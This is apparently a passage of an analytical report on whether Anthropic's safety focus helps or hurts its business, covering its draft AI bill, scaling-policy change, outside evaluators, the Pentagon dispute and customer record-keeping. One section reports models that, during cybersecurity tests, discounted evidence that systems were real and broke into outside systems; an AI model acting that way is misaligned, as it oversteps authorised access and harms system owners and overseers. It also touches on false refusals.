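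Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer. The bill would override several state laws on frontier AI, and it would not let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and on AI systems that escape containment, but overall he finds it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress.

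The draft bill is poor evidence for Lonsdale's charge. A company trying to keep small rivals out would want expensive standards, but Anthropic's bill let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price, which would be easy on newcomers. The bill is much better evidence that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from the government. Hashim agrees, reading it as the work of a company the executive branch had already targeted.

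Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill in a statement. He said that the damage threshold came from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answers the statement point by point. Mowshowitz replied that the government must be able to act against a dangerous model before arguing its case.

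Amodei answers the wider charge by saying that Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In his November essay, he also proposes that the government block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities, a rule that would apply equally to Anthropic.

### Broken promises, incidents and inspectors

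In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules tying stronger safeguards to more capable models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that the old policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. They say it also committed Anthropic to stop or delay training more advanced models if a model's abilities got ahead of the company's safeguards.

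Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its new safety targets were public goals "rather than being hard commitments". It gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a security standard that the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible". In exchange, Anthropic promised detailed risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

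These are reasonable grounds for changing a policy, but they also show that the original promise was a weak signal. Promising to pause requires no sacrifice until the time comes to do it, and Anthropic changed the rule before reaching the higher levels, where it expected to have to sacrifice more. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Customers should probably give more weight to what Anthropic has already given up than to what it says it would give up later.

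The incidents of summer 2026 bear more directly on whether businesses can trust Claude. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and continued. A bank that lets Claude act on its accounts has good reason to fear this behaviour.

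The disclosures are some evidence that Anthropic's concern for safety is sincere, since a company that was only pretending to care would have wanted to keep the incidents quiet. The evidence is limited, because the owners of the affected systems might have found out anyway. Anthropic's first explanation was also more favourable to the company than its later one. It wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did, but later backed away from that claim. The September assessment concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. Amodei conceded to Calvin that the company could have handled the letter better.

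Outside inspection is stronger evidence than disclosure because Anthropic does not choose everything the inspectors find. In October it gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Six people cannot examine everything a company of more than 5,000 does, and Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement, since no law requires it.

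ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published the estimate, which is awkward for Anthropic, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural break between models. Outsiders can't yet tell. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.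 Other news may have moved them, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. If Anthropic gained more from the announcement than it lost from the delay, a company that was only pretending to care about safety would have made the same announcement.

### When rivals say the same thing

Safety was the main topic on the opening day of Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, in September 2026. Amodei appeared with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, to discuss a joint product called Claudeforce. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) reports that they spent most of the time on the pace of AI development. Amodei said that Anthropic should improve its own practices and then organise the industry to "set standards for everyone". He argued for safety at a product launch, but the rules he asked for would make Anthropic less distinctive.

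Dario Amodei's rivals had already agreed with him in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." These statements were easy to make. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) notes that President Trump soon called the idea a "sick conspiracy", and that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it by 17 September.

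Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that within hours of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI published similar proposals and said it had taken a similar step with its next model.

Dubach doubts that Anthropic deserves the credit when rivals adopt safety policies like its own, because all of them face the same pressure from regulators. He expects safety to become a constraint on Anthropic rather than a lasting advantage. Whatever the cause, imitation weakens the investors' argument. Amodei's strategy succeeds when competitors copy Anthropic's practices, but each practice they copy gives customers one less reason to prefer Claude.

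A safety record takes years to build, so competitors can't copy it as quickly as they can copy an announcement. Even when several companies allow outside inspection, their terms can differ. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A careful buyer could compare those terms with Anthropic's.

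## What the safety emphasis costs Anthropic

Anthropic's focus on safety loses it some customers, makes its models harder to use for some who stay, and takes time and staff that could have gone into new models. The investors' case holds only if the extra business that safety brings in is worth more than all of this.

Anthropic's rapid growth doesn't settle whether its focus on safety is a net business advantage. Suppose a company's revenue rises from $10 billion to $30 billion in a year when it turns away $1 billion of business on principle. The company could clearly afford to lose that business, but its principles increased its revenue only if they brought in more than $1 billion that it would not otherwise have earned.

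### The break with the Pentagon

In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a secure platform run by Palantir. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* describes Claude as apparently the first large language model to work inside classified military systems. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human supervision. Dario Amodei argued that AI was not yet good enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

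American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela on 3 January 2026, reportedly using Claude. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used, and the question alarmed the Pentagon, though Anthropic denies that it was meant as criticism. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label restricts military contractors' use of a supplier.

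Hegseth also wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* pointed out that, taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on. The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower, covering only the use of its products in Defense Department work. Two days later the department ordered its offices to remove those products within 180 days.

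OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks failing. Sam Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Albergotti. If OpenAI really got the same limits, Anthropic did not lose the contract over the limits alone. Anthropic had been quarrelling with the administration since May 2025 over state AI laws and police use of AI, and Amodei had made his objections public. But Altman also said the Pentagon already "reflects" these principles in law and policy, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's contract adds to them.

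### How much business Anthropic lost

Mathews reported that the contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than $180 million a day.

Losing other customers who worked for the military was a much bigger danger. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the court record, says that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. By September the company said the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to give a high figure because it was asking judges to recognise the harm. The $60 billion in Axios' headline is the total that investors had put into the company, not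 a loss.

Even losses of that size would have been hard to see in the accounts. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at $14 billion in February. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the company's figure for May as $47 billion. If the designation cost Anthropic $2 billion in the first nine months of the year, that was about 6% of the $33.1 billion it earned. Such a loss would have been affordable, though it was ten times the value of the contract.

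Investors were divided over Anthropic's stand, but some did not expect it to cost the company much. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position but disliked seeing it argued in public. He told Mathews that he expected no real damage from losing "just one contract". Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital praised Amodei as a champion of ethics.

The largest shareholders were more cautious. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Even Lightspeed contacted other investors, along with the firm Iconiq, to look for a way out. Neither Mathews nor Albergotti mentions Menlo or Ganesan, so their position is unclear. Their absence is only weak evidence of disapproval, since Anthropic had asked at least one investor to say nothing.

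### What Anthropic gained by refusing

Claude became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Android's stores in the days after OpenAI announced its deal, and Anthropic said it gained more new users the following Monday than on any previous day. In a leaked memo, Amodei told employees that the public saw them "as the heroes".

Most of these people were probably individual users, while businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. To bring in $200 million at $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 830,000 new subscribers who each stayed for a year. It could plausibly have gained that many, but downloads are free, so they don't show how many people paid.

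The refusal may have helped Anthropic more in recruitment. Axios reported that defense officials believed Amodei was partly addressing engineers at rival companies. Some of them did respond, with employees of OpenAI and Google filing a court brief in support of Anthropic. Gains in recruitment could make up for what Anthropic publicly gave up, though nobody has shown that they did.

### Where the designation stands

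Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She permanently blocked Trump's ban across the government, Hegseth's order to contractors and one designation. Her order still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

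A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work, though they may still use it in their other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The loss of military work may therefore be temporary, but it has already lasted most of a year, and a victory in court would not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude again.

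The appeals court's reasoning is awkward for the business case, because Anthropic's backers say that safety makes Claude more reliable. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the two judges in the majority sided with the Pentagon, a large customer, and thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly.

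Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Her distinction matters to ordinary buyers too, because a company can plan around limits it knows about in advance. Few banks want either of the uses Anthropic refused the Pentagon, so they are more likely to run into false refusals.

Other suppliers could face the same treatment if they restrict how the military uses their products. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors in general less certain of their position. So far, though, the harm has fallen on Anthropic, while OpenAI has gained a customer.

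### Monitoring that customers did not want

Anthropic's monitoring for misuse affected many more of its customers. A hacker with several stolen accounts might use one to ask Claude for a list of a company's servers, another to ask about a flaw in old software, and a third to have it write a short program. Each request looks like ordinary technical work. A system that deletes each request immediately after checking it can't compare it with later ones, so it will probably miss the attack.

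Anthropic gave this reason for the 30-day record-keeping that came with Fable 5 in June 2026. It said the change applied to organisations with zero data retention, under which the AI supplier keeps no record of a customer's requests and answers. The change did not affect individual subscribers, whose records the company already kept. The safety measure therefore affected the customers who had taken the most trouble over confidentiality.

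Their objections were mostly practical. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that businesses have to tell their clients about each new supplier that holds client data, and then change their contracts. Many also have to follow rules about who may read privileged legal papers, confidential financial information or drug safety reports. If a reviewer at Anthropic opened a flagged conversation, a bank or law firm could be breaking those rules even if the reviewer found nothing wrong.

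Some large companies limited their use of Anthropic's models. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) describes an investigation The Information published on 14 September. Palantir wanted an irrevocable promise of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its software. Nvidia used them only for less sensitive tasks and relied on its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does a lot of government work, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model on proprietary cybersecurity projects. 华尔街见闻's *反噬来了，英伟达限制使用 Anthropic 模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, adds that a large American utility cancelled plans to test Fable on critical power infrastructure.

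These accounts all depend on The Information's unnamed sources, and none of the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. All the reported restrictions except Palantir's and the utility's are partial. Nvidia kept using Claude, and it has its own models to promote. But the customers were worried about the very thing Anthropic claims to sell. They feared that an AI supplier might learn from their intellectual property, and Anthropic's assurance that it never trains on business customers' data without permission did not reassure them enough.

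### Moving the records to the customer

At the start of September, Anthropic had announced a remedy called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in storage that the customer already rents from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer holds the encryption keys and decides who has access. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop biological weapons. It sends any warning to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

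More than 100 organisations helped with the design, including Visa, Mastercard and a group representing the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. They also need staff to handle the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank with a large security department can do this more easily than a small law firm.

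This cost may be mostly temporary, because the system went into public beta in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement said the safeguards would let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business for the first time. But Anthropic chose the quotation, and the customer was praising the control it had over its own data, while monitoring for misuse was the obstacle that Anthropic had to make acceptable.

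Anthropic also gave up some safety to keep these customers. It had said effective detection required stored records, yet it offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. Even when the system works as planned, Anthropic must rely on the customer to act on a warning, and the person misusing Claude may work for that customer.

Rivals face much of the same resistance from customers. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, and The Information found that customers were also worried about OpenAI's use of their data. Microsoft used those worries to promote its own AI products and isolated cloud services. A business that left Anthropic over stored records might face the same problem at OpenAI, which probably limited how many customers left.

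### The price of going slower

Amodei has described safety as a commercial handicap. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and that "we make it even harder for ourselves" by doing more safety work than other companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, also reports Amodei's earlier view that Anthropic would lose and cease to exist if it sat on the sidelines.

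Amodei's statement that safety made growth harder is hard to reconcile with Lightspeed's claim that the two don't really conflict. He was partly praising his own company, since he said it did more than its competitors. But he had just raised $30 billion and was trying to keep revenue growing tenfold a year, so he had little to gain from saying this to investors.

Anthropic's recent growth allows a rough estimate of what the six-week delay to its next model could cost. Its revenue rose by $5.2 billion from the second quarter to the third. If revenue would otherwise have kept rising at that rate, all the growth depended on new models, and the delay pushed everything back by six weeks, Anthropic would earn about $2.4 billion less in each later quarter until it caught up. That is twelve times the value of the Pentagon contract. The real cost is probably much smaller, because sales of existing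 models can still grow and Anthropic may make up some of the time before release.

The cost also depends on what competitors do. When Anthropic held back its first Claude, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became a household name. This time OpenAI says it is being cautious too. If both companies wait six weeks, customers have no new reason to switch between them, and each loses much less than it would by waiting alone. Anthropic would therefore lose less business by being cautious if the whole industry slowed down, as Amodei has called for.

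Public shareholders now bear some of the disadvantages of Anthropic's safety emphasis. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Before Anthropic went public, Axios suggested that this obligation could lead some investors to value the shares less highly, especially if another dispute like the one with the Pentagon drew attention to it. The market still valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion on its first day of trading.

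Anthropic has also given power to a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discusses what would make a safety commitment last when it seriously conflicts with profit. Anthropic has not yet faced that conflict as a public company with falling sales. Shareholders whose investment is growing quickly can overlook a lost contract or a six-week delay, but they would have much more reason to object if customers were already leaving.
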